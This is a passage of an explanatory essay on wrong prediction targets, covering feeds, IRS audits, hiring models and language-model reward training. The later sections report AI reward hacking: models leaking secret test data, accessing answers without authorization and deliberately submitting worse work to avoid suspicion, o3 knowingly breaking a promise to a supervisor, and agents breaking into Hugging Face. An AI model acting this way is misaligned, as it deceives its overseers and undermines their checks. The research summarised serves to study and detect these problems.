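The team then built a third feed for each user. They scored each of the roughly 20 tweets 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, −1 if the user didn't, and 0 if the user was indifferent, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

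This is a flaw if a feed should help people understand their opponents, but not if it should give people what they say they want. In a further version, the team broke ties between equally popular tweets by favouring those without hostility towards either side's opponents. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side. Users' ratings alone hadn't been enough to produce this improvement, which came from adding a second goal that the researchers chose.

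These results are only suggestive. The new feed drew from only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had already selected, and nobody used it for any length of time. Companies also seldom have survey answers for the posts they need to rank, so they would have to predict those answers, which would introduce new errors. The political effects may not last. Milli and colleagues discuss experiments on Facebook and Instagram that changed people's feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on how users felt about their political opponents.

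### What makes a repair hold

Developers need some measure of the goal other than the new label, or they can't tell whether a new target has helped. The random tax audits provided one, although Black and colleagues note that even these miss some evasion by people with high incomes. The IRS's usual measure of success is much weaker. This is the "no-change rate", the share of audits that bring in no extra money, and a low rate is supposed to show that the agency is auditing the right people. But *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a review by Congress's auditors at the GAO, explains that the IRS counts an audit as a success if the taxpayer simply doesn't reply.

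Suppose the IRS writes to 100 people and 60 never answer. Of the 40 who do, 20 owe money and 20 don't. The official no-change rate is 20 per cent because it counts the 60 non-replies as successful audits, but the rate among people who answered is 50 per cent. The IRS told GAO that Black taxpayers are more likely not to reply, so using these "successes" to plan future audits could steer the agency back towards Black taxpayers, even with a better model. GAO recommended calculating the rate without the non-replies. The IRS agreed, and in January 2025 it said it planned to include such figures in that June's review of its selection system.

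A repair also requires that the organization running the system want the new target. The IRS had a reason to look for overclaimed credits, since the White House budget office had named them as a priority for reducing improper payments. But according to Elzayn and colleagues, Congress doesn't require the agency to put them ahead of other unpaid tax, so the agency could change its target. Social media companies have a stronger reason to keep their old one. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that these companies earn advertising revenue by capturing attention. A feed that people prefer but spend less time on would cost the companies money, much as the illness label would have cost a payer some of its savings on avoidable care.

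How easily people can respond to the measure also matters. A patient can't change an X-ray to get a higher score from the knee model, but taxpayers can change what they report, which is one reason the IRS keeps the details of its selection secret. People who post on social media can see within hours what attracted attention and do more of it, as publishers on Facebook did. (Rewards used to train language models have a similar weakness, because training adjusts the model to whatever earns the reward.) Milli and colleagues reranked tweets that people had written for the old system, so their experiment couldn't show what people would write for the new one. A company that adopted their feed would have to measure its effects again once writers had learned which posts it promoted.

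## Whether a wrong target can be found before deployment

American hospitals and the IRS were already using their targets when researchers showed what was wrong with them. Finding such mistakes earlier is hard, partly because teams that choose a poor target usually have sensible reasons.

Passi and Barocas watched one team do this. One of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company from June to November 2017 and conducted more than 50 interviews. The project was at a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which sells car dealers "leads", the details of people who want to buy a car on credit but have poor or short credit histories.

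### How CarCorp's target changed

CarCorp wanted to improve the quality of its leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Staff disagreed about what quality meant. Some thought it depended on a person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a lead was good for a dealer if that dealer could finance the purchase. Because dealers approve different people for financing, the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them.

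To learn which leads dealers approve, a model would need records of their decisions. CarCorp had processed nearly two million leads in 2017, but few dealers reported which ones they had approved, since they gained little by doing so. The data scientists advised the company to start collecting this information. In the meantime, the data scientists and business analysts looked for something they could predict from the existing data.

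Credit scores seemed promising because dealers rely on them. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, which overlapped because one supplier might use 476 to 525 and another 451 to 500. According to market research and trade wisdom, people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get finance, so the analysts suggested simplifying the task by sorting the ranges into two classes and predicting which class each person belonged to.

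This didn't help with people in the 476 to 525 range, who could be in either class. The models separated them only slightly better than chance. Free tax data by postcode made no difference. The company decided not to buy credit bureau data, partly because nobody could tell whether it would help without buying it first, and the project stopped two months later.

Each step was reasonable, but together they took the team far from its original goal. The team replaced quality with the ability to get finance, then with a dealer's decision, and finally with a credit score above 500. The last target would have excluded everyone below 500, including people some dealers might have financed. Predicting dealers' decisions also had a drawback, because a model would have learned any prejudice in them. When an analyst later explained the failure, he talked about how hard it is to tell low credit scores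 apart, not about whether dealers were getting better leads. RAND's interviewees often blamed misunderstandings between managers and engineers, but at CarCorp the two sides talked throughout and changed the target together.

The project stopped because its predictions were poor, and nobody seems to have rejected the target itself. With an accurate model, the company would probably have gone ahead.

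### Why predictable targets win

Guerdan and colleagues found similar habits when they interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care. The researchers call this way of working "bricolage", the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things from whatever is at hand. The interviewees balanced five criteria for a target: whether it measured the right thing (validity), how well a model could predict it, how simple it was to explain and maintain, whether it would work at other schools or hospitals, and how much data and staff time it would require.

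When teams choose a target, predictability has an advantage over validity because a single number can express it. One interviewee used an AUC of 0.7 as the cutoff for going ahead with a project. Validity has no equivalent number, so such a rule would reject a good target with an AUC of 0.68 and accept a bad one with 0.80.

Another interviewee wanted to predict complications of diabetes and started with a cardiovascular outcome. That proved hard to predict, so the interviewee switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the biological measurements the model already used. Some of the improvement may have come from this overlap between the features and the label. The interviewee accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more if the model were meant for use in a clinic.

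Guerdan and colleagues call this strategy "swapping". Their interviewees also borrowed targets from earlier projects, combined several outcomes into one, refined definitions, and used easily obtained substitutes that they could check against a better measure. This sometimes worked well. A team at an online maths platform used students' performance on an early lesson as a proxy for reading ability, after checking it against test scores from the few schools that had them. Someone defining animal diseases went through 20 to 30 rounds of revision with vets and was content if about 10 per cent of cases were still mislabelled.

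A preference for simplicity could also lead teams to choose a less valid measure. One interviewee built a model that combined several outcomes to measure students' "engagement", but engineers and product managers distrusted it when its results contradicted their beliefs about new features. The interviewee went back to a single outcome that they regarded as hard data. This is a poor reason to drop a measure, since a measure isn't much use if its results can never contradict what people already believe.

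Only one of the fifteen interviewees described abandoning a project because of a flaw like this. The model was supposed to flag patients at a general clinic who might have coeliac disease, and it predicted test results accurately. But only patients who had already looked ill to a doctor had test results, so the model might not work for everyone else. The interviewee spotted the problem because of a personal interest in biostatistics. The study explains how poor targets persist but can't show how often they do, because it recruited people through the researchers' own contacts and relied on participants' memories.

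### A hiring model that passes the usual test

An invented example helps show what different checks can catch. A call centre wants to hire good customer service staff. Turnover is expensive and payroll records show how long people stay, so the company trains a model to predict whether an applicant would stay for two years.

Half of the company's 400 past hires are strong and resolve 90 per cent of their calls, while the rest resolve 60 per cent. Half of each group are also carers, with young children or sick relatives. The carers tend to leave sooner because the company changes shifts at short notice.

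| Past hires | Number | Stayed two years | Calls resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, not carers | 100 | 80% | 90% |
| Strong, carers | 100 | 50% | 90% |
| Weaker, not carers | 100 | 50% | 60% |
| Weaker, carers | 100 | 20% | 60% |

Suppose the model's estimate of each group's chance of staying is exactly right. It is then perfectly calibrated, since half of the people with a score of 50 per cent stay, whether or not they are carers. Now 400 similar people apply for 200 jobs, and the company hires those with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. It will take all 100 strong applicants who aren't carers, about 50 strong carers and about 50 weaker applicants who aren't carers. The other 50 or so strong carers will lose out to people who are worse at the job.

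### Asking what the label measures

The easiest checks need little or no new data. Jacobs and Wallach set out seven tests of construct validity, and *Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of the user guide to the Fairlearn software toolkit, restates them as plain questions.

| Test | Question | Tenure as a measure of good staff |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the measurements look plausible? | Yes, since people who are bad at a job often leave it |
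| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No. It omits how staff treat customers and includes the effects of shifts and childcare |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures of the same thing? | Partly. It has a correlation of 0.3 with being strong at the job |
| Discriminant validity | Is it related to other things only as much as it should be? | No. It has an equally large correlation with not being a carer |
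| Predictive validity | Does it predict relevant outcomes that aren't part of it? | Perhaps, if customers complain less about long-serving staff |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support interesting hypotheses about the construct? | Doubtful. Training should produce better staff, but rivals may then hire them away |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | The company hires fewer carers and has less reason to fix its shifts |

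Testing tenure only against job performance isn't enough, because tenure is as much a measure of not being a carer as of being good at the work. Sixty-five per cent of strong staff stayed, compared with 35 per cent of weaker staff, and a company that looked only at this difference would conclude that tenure was a rough but usable measure of performance. But 65 per cent of non-carers also stayed, compared with 35 per cent of carers, although the two groups were equally good at the job.

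Jacobs and Wallach also recommend checking reliability, meaning whether a measure gives similar results when nothing has changed. They cite a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model based on students' test scores. A reliability check would have raised doubts about those scores, but tenure as a measure would pass, because payroll records give the same dates every time.

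All these tests depend on somebody thinking of the right comparison. If nobody at the call centre thinks about carers, nobody will calculate that correlation. Jacobs and Wallach demonstrate the tests on systems whose faults were already known, which is easier than finding a fault nobody suspects.

A different set of questions is better at finding problems that come from how the data arose. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, outline such a set for organizations deciding whether to build a model at all. They object to ordinary checklists because a list of steps to complete before release presupposes a release. Their key question is what one would ask an oracle that knew the future. The call centre might ask, "If we hire this applicant, how many customers' problems will they solve?" Once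 that question is written down, tenure looks like an odd substitute for the number of problems solved.

The organization then describes how the recorded outcome differs from the oracle's answer, for whom the difference is likely to be largest, and whether the decision affects the outcome. It also compares the people in the training data with those the model will score. The call centre would have to admit that it knows the tenure only of people it hired, and that its own shift patterns drive some of them away. Answering the questions can reveal decision dependency and missing outcomes, but not how much damage either does, and an organization keen to build the model can answer too favourably. Coston and colleagues call their proposal an initial step and say that it can't by itself justify using a model.

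### Comparing the score with a second measure

To find out how large the problem is, the company needs a measure of the goal that doesn't come from the label. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues explain how to test an algorithm against such a measure in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), which draws on their work with dozens of health care providers, insurers and other organizations. They report that wrong targets were a far more common cause of bias in that work than unrepresentative data, and warn that no basic check will reveal a wrong target. Somebody has to say what the algorithm should predict and test its predictions against that.

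The auditor first writes down the ideal target and the actual one, and chooses which groups to compare. The auditor then runs the calibration test from the hospital study, using the second measure as the outcome.

At the call centre, the second measure could be the share of calls resolved. Among people with a score of 50 per cent, carers resolve 90 per cent of their calls and everyone else resolves 60 per cent. Carers have to be much better at the job to get the same score, and the company could find this in past records before using the model on applicants.

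The audit fails if the second measure is biased too. If carers mostly worked quiet shifts with easy calls, their resolution rate would overstate how well they handle calls. The audit can also miss harm to any group the auditor didn't compare, and many employers don't record who is a carer.

A suitable measure may not exist until somebody builds it. One large hospital was worried about the Emergency Severity Index, which nearly every American emergency department uses to decide whom to see first. The index combines a nurse's judgement with a forecast of how many resources the patient will use, and resource use varies with race and insurance. The hospital's records had no column showing who had needed urgent attention, so Obermeyer and colleagues asked emergency doctors and nurses to list the conditions they wouldn't want to miss. The team then worked with doctors and data scientists to translate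 the list into diagnoses, laboratory tests and outcomes in the records. By this measure, the index was much better at catching critical conditions in White patients than in Black patients. The team focused mainly on missed cases, because quickly assessing someone who turns out to be fine does little harm.

A second measure can also support the choice of target. Coston and colleagues cite a study of the child welfare tool in Allegheny County, which predicts whether a child will be removed from home. Children with high scores were more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries. This is some evidence that removal is related to harm, but an overall relationship doesn't show that removal is an equally good proxy for every group.

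American courts have sometimes asked employers for a more direct measure. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that had set a minimum height and weight for new staff. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the prison wanted strong employees but used body size as a proxy instead of testing strength, which discriminated against women.

### Repeating the analysis with several proxies

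Any second measure may be flawed, so the playbook recommends using as many as possible. The hospital study, for example, compared patients' blood tests and blood pressure as well as their illnesses. The call centre could add complaints and supervisors' ratings. If the measures lead to different conclusions, at least one of them is misleading.

Agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose proxies A and B each equal the construct C plus an error, e, that is unrelated to C. Then

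Cov(A, B) = Var(C) + Cov(e_A, e_B)

The proxies may agree because both track the construct or because they share an error. If supervisors mark carers down for turning down late shifts, their ratings will agree with tenure for a bad reason. Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement can give a "false sense of security". Their example is COMPAS, whose scores would probably agree with those of other tools that treat arrests as crimes.

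Ratings also contain ordinary human error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides this error into parts that come from the item, the person judging it and the occasion. The call centre could have several supervisors rate the same recorded calls twice. That would identify harsh supervisors and days when they rated carelessly, but it would miss a bias that every supervisor shared, such as dislike of a regional accent, because their ratings would still agree.

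### A trial judged on the real goal

The most direct check is to try the system on a small scale and measure the outcome the organization cares about. The call centre could fill a random selection of vacancies with the model's help and the rest in the usual way, then compare how many calls the new staff in each group resolve. The trial would catch a bad label, but it would also catch inaccurate predictions or recruiters who ignored the scores.

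Even so, the tenure model would pass. Of every 200 people it picks, about 150 are strong, so its hires would resolve 82.5 per cent of calls. If the usual method is no better than picking at random, its hires would resolve 75 per cent. The company would see a gain of 7.5 points and might roll the model out. A model that ranked applicants perfectly by calls resolved would reach 90 per cent. The tenure model also fills only a quarter of the jobs with carers, who make up half of the strong applicants.

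A trial compares only the options included in it, so to catch the wrong target here, the company would also need to test a model with a different target, or look at who got hired as well as the average. About 60 hires by each method would usually be enough to detect a 7.5-point difference. But the results would take months, and the trial is already a small deployment in which people miss out on jobs, so the paper checks should come first.

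### Define the goal first, or start from the data

In the traditional approach to measurement, researchers define the construct, design a way to measure it and only then collect data. Jacobs and Wallach accept other orders but want developers to state and test their assumptions before anyone uses the measurements. Without a definition, developers have nothing to check a label against. Some researchers go further and want teams to register their target before training a model, so that they can't quietly change it to suit the results.

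Guerdan and colleagues reply that data scientists can rarely collect data designed for a chosen target. Data scientists learn what their records can support by working with them, and making them fix the target in advance would be like "blindfolding the bricoleur". Guerdan and colleagues point to software development, where methods that let teams adjust as they go replaced rigid plans. They would rather give data scientists better tools, such as ways to compare possible targets or to judge whether a borrowed one suits its new setting. They also accept that improvisation needs limits. Because several of the projects they studied had lowered their standards of validity to gain accuracy or simplicity, they suggest that teams set a minimum for each criterion before starting.

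This brings the two sides quite close, because a team can't set a minimum standard of validity without some idea of what it wants to measure. CarCorp defined a good lead early on, but its target drifted anyway, so it also needed to check each new target against that definition. The company had enough approval records to see that credit scores improved its forecasts of who could get finance. Before the team decided to treat everyone with a score below 500 as a bad lead, the same records might have shown how many of these people had got finance through dealers.

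A team may also have good reasons to change the definition. The call centre's managers might decide that turnover is so expensive that a good employee is partly one who stays. That would be legitimate, but they should choose it openly, not adopt it by default because they have payroll data. Guerdan and colleagues are right that working within limits can produce clever targets, but this isn't clearly better than having the right data. The interviewee behind the reading proxy said the team would simply have collected test results if it had had unlimited access.

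### Whether the checks change outcomes

Comparing the target with a second measure has the best record of exposing a wrong target. It revealed the faults in the hospital algorithm and the tax audits, and led to a less biased experimental label for the algorithm and changes in how audits were selected. Both systems were already in use, but the hospital comparison relied on ordinary medical records, so a developer with similar records could have run it before selling the product. Obermeyer and colleagues say that the algorithms they retrained in later work were far fairer and also performed better, though this is their assessment of their own work. In the emergency triage case, they had demonstrated the bias by 2021 but were still preparing to build a replacement.

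The validity tests and the oracle question have less evidence behind them. Jacobs and Wallach make a good case that their tests could have predicted several well-known harms, but they knew about the harms when they applied the tests. Coston and colleagues illustrate their questions with hypothetical answers. None of these works compares teams that used a check with similar teams that didn't, so they can't show how many bad targets the checks would stop.

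The coeliac project shows that a team can find a flaw before deployment and act on it, even when the model is accurate and several groups in the organization want the project to go ahead. It also shows that the outcome can depend on what one person happens to know. After the project ended, the same interviewee came across case-control methods, biostatistical techniques that suited the project's data. With them, the team might have been able to fix the model instead of dropping it.

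## What happens when the target is a training reward

The hospital's cost model could score patients, but it couldn't order scans to raise their costs. Language model developers turn the target into a reward, and training changes the model until its behaviour earns more of that reward. Many AI safety researchers think a wrong target does more harm as systems get stronger, because a stronger system searches more widely and is more likely to find responses that score highly without serving the goal.

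Raji and colleagues objected that such fears assume the system can carry out its objective. The objection was fair for the products they had in mind, but recent models have found some inventive ways to get high scores.

### From judgments to a reward

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a huge collection of documents. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. In this last stage, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely.

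People can't rate millions of responses, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to do it. Human judges, or another AI system, compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each response a score r, and its training adjusts the scores until they fit the judges' choices. A common formula is

P(judges prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

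If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that judges will choose A 73 per cent of the time. With a two-point lead, it predicts 88 per cent. The reward model can then score responses that no person has read.

Developers want helpful answers, but judges record which answer they approve of, perhaps after a minute's reading, and they can't penalize a mistake they don't notice. The reward model only estimates that approval, and its estimates are least reliable for responses unlike any the judges compared.

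For programming tasks, developers can test the code instead of using judges, but passing the tests is also a proxy. If the only test of a sorting program checks that it turns the list 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, a program that returns 1, 2, 3 for every list will pass.

How quickly a behaviour spreads depends on more than its reward. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a rule for GRPO, a training method that compares each response with other responses to the same prompt. In each batch of training,

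gain in a behaviour's weight = constant × π × Ā

where π is the share of responses that show the behaviour and Ā is their average advantage, meaning how far they score above the rest of their group. Suppose a cheating trick appears in 1 per cent of responses and has an advantage of 2, while mild flattery appears in half of them and has an advantage of 0.2. The trick gains 0.02 times the constant and the flattery gains 0.1, so the flattery spreads five times as fast at first. The trick will speed up as it becomes more common.

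### What selection does to an imperfect score

Random noise, which averages out in ordinary prediction, matters more when someone picks the cases with the highest scores. Let the score be U = V + e, where V is a response's true value and e is the error, and suppose both are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Value and error then account for equal parts of the variation in scores, so

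E[V | U = u] = [Cov(V, U) / Var(U)] × u = u/2

Responses that score 4 have an average value of 2, and the other 2 points are error. The imaginary house buyer lost money in the same way, because owners accepted only the offers that were too high.

If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 responses, its score will average about 3.5 and its value about 1.8. With 1,000 responses, the averages rise to about 4.6 and 2.3. Choosing from more responses widens the gap between score and value, but it still produces better responses.

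That reassuring result depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors almost never occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution they are rare but not negligible. Suppose the probability density of a large error x falls in proportion to 1/x⁴. For high scores, the expected value is then approximately

E[V | U = u] ≈ 4/u

A response with a score of 20 would have an average value of about 0.2, compared with 10 if the errors were normal. At a score of 100, the average value is about 0.04, hardly better than the average of 0 a developer would get by picking at random. Values near 20 practically never occur, but errors near 20 sometimes do, so a score of 20 almost certainly comes from an error. For example, a program that alters its own tests gets full marks however bad it is.

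Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise for it. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton demonstrated it for reward models in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised responses against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

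Training is worse than selection in one way that the equations leave out. A hospital chooses among existing patients, so the most extreme score it can encounter is one that a patient already has. Training produces new responses, and each round builds on those that scored well in the last, so the model can end up making errors that would not have appeared in any sample of its original responses.

### The update that flattered users

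On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, by OpenAI's count.

OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

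For example, suppose the total reward is (1 − w) × quality + w × approval, where users' approval is the new signal and w is its weight.

| Response | Quality | Approval | Reward when w = 0.2 | Reward when w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Training favours candour until w passes about 0.43, and then it favours flattery. Neither signal has become less accurate.

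OpenAI tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but no test specifically measured flattery, and the company decided to launch. The user trial couldn't have been much help, because it used thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns to measure approval, which was itself the wrong target. Similarly, the school district couldn't have used its labels to identify the students whom nobody had referred.

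In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Feeds ranked by engagement have a similar problem, because they treat an immediate reaction as a sign of lasting preference.

The case is good evidence that a reasonable-looking reward can make a widely used product worse, but weaker evidence about which reward caused the problem. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it called its account an early assessment. Nobody has published a comparison that changes only the thumbs-up signal, the way Obermeyer and colleagues changed only the label.

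The repair was also quick. OpenAI saw by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day. It promised to test for flattery and to treat it as a reason to block a launch. Hospitals, by contrast, used the cost algorithm for years before anyone outside noticed its bias. But flattery is easy to notice. A model that gave subtly worse medical advice to people who seemed less educated might have stayed in use much longer.

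### Scoring that rewards guessing

Tests can also encourage unwanted behaviour, because developers train and choose models to do well on them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models confidently state falsehoods. When they asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

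Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has a probability p of being right, it scores p points on average, so guessing is better for the score than "I don't know" whenever p is above 0. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 25 per cent chance of guessing correctly on each of the others. The model that answers "I don't know" to the other 40 scores 60 and gives no false answers. The model that guesses scores 70 on average, with 30 false answers, and ranks higher on a league table.

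A penalty changes this. If each wrong answer costs c points, a guess earns p − c(1 − p) on average, so it pays only when

p > c / (1 + c)

If each wrong answer loses one point, a model should guess only when it is more likely than not to be right. The guessing model's score falls to 40, while the other model's stays at 60.

Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the main existing tests are scored instead of adding special tests for false statements, because a few such tests can't outweigh the many that penalise uncertainty. This is another form of the flattery problem, in which a good signal has little effect because its share of the total is too small.

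Better scoring wouldn't prevent every false statement. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that fits the statistics of ordinary text well will produce some errors even if the text contains none. For example, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong before later training. Their argument about scoring explains why later training leaves so many of these errors in place. The arithmetic of that argument is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show what share of false statements a new scoring rule would prevent.

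### Cheating and what spreads with it

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward without doing what the designers wanted. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a famous early case. An agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle in one spot and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

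Newer models find less obvious exploits. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes several. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a secret test set. Anthropic's Claude Mythos got unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

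A flawed reward can also damage unrelated behaviour. Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. The company's explanation is that a language model has learned from its training text what many kinds of people are like. On this account, when training rewards cheating, the model also picks up other traits of the sort of person who cheats.

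If that is right, what cheating implies about the model's character should matter as much as the cheating itself. Developers can apply this idea through inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed, so that using it no longer suggests dishonesty. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy that can still leave the model with undesirable habits.

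*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers a more general account that doesn't rely on personalities. It applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a population. In simplified form,

change in a trait's average ∝ Cov(trait, reward)

Training can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't affect the reward. In one simulation, the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A separate trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated. It couldn't spread if no action displayed it. Similarly, if confident answers are right more often, training for correctness may also make a model sound more confident when it is wrong.

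In the hospital, the wrong label distorted only the choice of patients for extra care. A flawed reward for programming can change how a model answers unrelated questions, so developers can't check only the tasks on which they used the reward.

Good behaviour also seems to generalise. OpenAI trained a model on mostly standard tasks and a small fraction that rewarded beneficial traits, and its behaviour improved well beyond those examples. *Beam Model Technical Report* found that changes in the reward function accurately predicted how far training would suppress misbehaviour. These results suggest that developers can replace a wrong target, at least when they know which behaviour to stop rewarding.

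### Models that side with their grader

Unlike the boat agent, which had no concept of being graded, a language model has been trained on text about graders, tests and rewards, and it can reason about what its own grader is likely to reward. Researchers call a model that acts on such reasoning a reward-seeker. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Alexander Meinke, a co-author of the Højmark paper, explains why reward-seeking isn't the same as reward hacking.

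| | Reasons about what will score well | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as intended | Leaves the tests alone because a grader might catch it cheating | Solves the task |
| Exploits the reward | Cheats on the tests because it expects a higher score | The circling boat |

The top left cell is the troublesome one. A reward-seeker that expects competent supervision behaves well and earns the same reward as a model that simply does what its developers want, so training doesn't select for one over the other. Their behavior diverges when the grader is absent or easy to fool.

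To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. They had a language model write thousands of documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers, about an imaginary world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. In some documents, OpenAI's grader rewards single quotation marks in code while its leadership insists on double ones. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on a set with the preferences reversed. With f as a feature of the code, such as single quotation marks, they measured

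gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and the other authority doesn't) − (rate of f when the preferences are reversed)

The gap is 1 for a model that always follows the grader, −1 for one that always follows the other authority, and 0 for one that ignores both. For most comparisons, the team used log-odds so that features that were already very common or very rare still counted properly. The authorities' preferences need to conflict because, in early trials that included only one authority's preference, models often assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing.

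The main test used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one long reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The versions differed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which suggests that the later ones hadn't simply become better at learning from documents.

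The team then tested a behavior that matters more than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish its task without the tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

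The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, close to its rate before reading any documents, even though the documents in that condition also told it that OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty was what made it honest. In one example, the model recalled the leaders' view, reasoned that the grader ran unit tests, and wrote of its plan, "This is explicit deception", before carrying it out.

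Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied two models that had learned to alter test files. On short programming tasks, one of these models shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 without the training. The documents never mentioned altering test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that specific way of cheating.

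This is the best evidence so far that training on a reward can teach a model to pursue its grader's approval, but it comes from a single training run and from unfinished versions of o3, not the product OpenAI released. The method had mixed results when the team tested it on models they had trained to please a particular authority. It correctly identified the ones trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks, possibly because that training hadn't fully worked.

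*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt by a participant in an AI safety course to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The attempt found no such effect. Olmo's training may have been too light to produce reward-seeking, the o3 result may not be typical, or the documents may not have influenced the model as intended. Højmark and colleagues warn that they needed many attempts to get their method working, and that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret. Their caution is sensible, but it also makes their hypothesis harder to refute.

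An incident outside the laboratory may support the o3 result. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Meinke argues that training can't have rewarded that particular act, and that the agents must therefore have arrived at it by pursuing a high score.

Reward-seeking weakens the checks that developers would use to find a wrong target. An auditor can compare a hospital's scores with blood tests because the cost model doesn't change its scores during an audit. A language model may treat an audit as another grader to satisfy. In some of the tests by Højmark and colleagues, models chose the users' preference and explained that a grader would reward this. OpenAI researchers found that by the end of capability training, this kind of reasoning was so elaborate that they sometimes couldn't tell whether a model thought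 it was being tested. Models also guess wrong about what a test rewards. For example, a model may recognize a safety test but conclude that it rewards obeying a dangerous instruction, when the model should refuse.

### A correct reward is not enough

Even when the reward matches the intended goal, a model can earn it in training and learn a different goal. Højmark and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which an agent playing a video game was rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran to the right.

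The reward was correct, since the designers wanted the agent to get the coin. But "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training could favour one over the other. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective would have failed in use because its records reflected past treatment. The coin agent's training levels had no such distortion, but two different goals fitted them equally well.

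The usual remedy is more varied training. If the designers had put the coin in different places, running to the right would often have failed, and the agent would have had to learn to find the coin. This works when the unwanted goal sometimes earns less reward than the intended one. A competent agent whose goal is reward itself works out what each new environment rewards and does it, so adding environments may never reveal that goal.

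More variety in training environments could even make reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts. In a single environment, a model can use all of them to learn tricks that work only there. If the attempts are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, the model has only ten in which to learn each one's tricks, but it can still use all 10,000 to get better at working out what the grader rewards.

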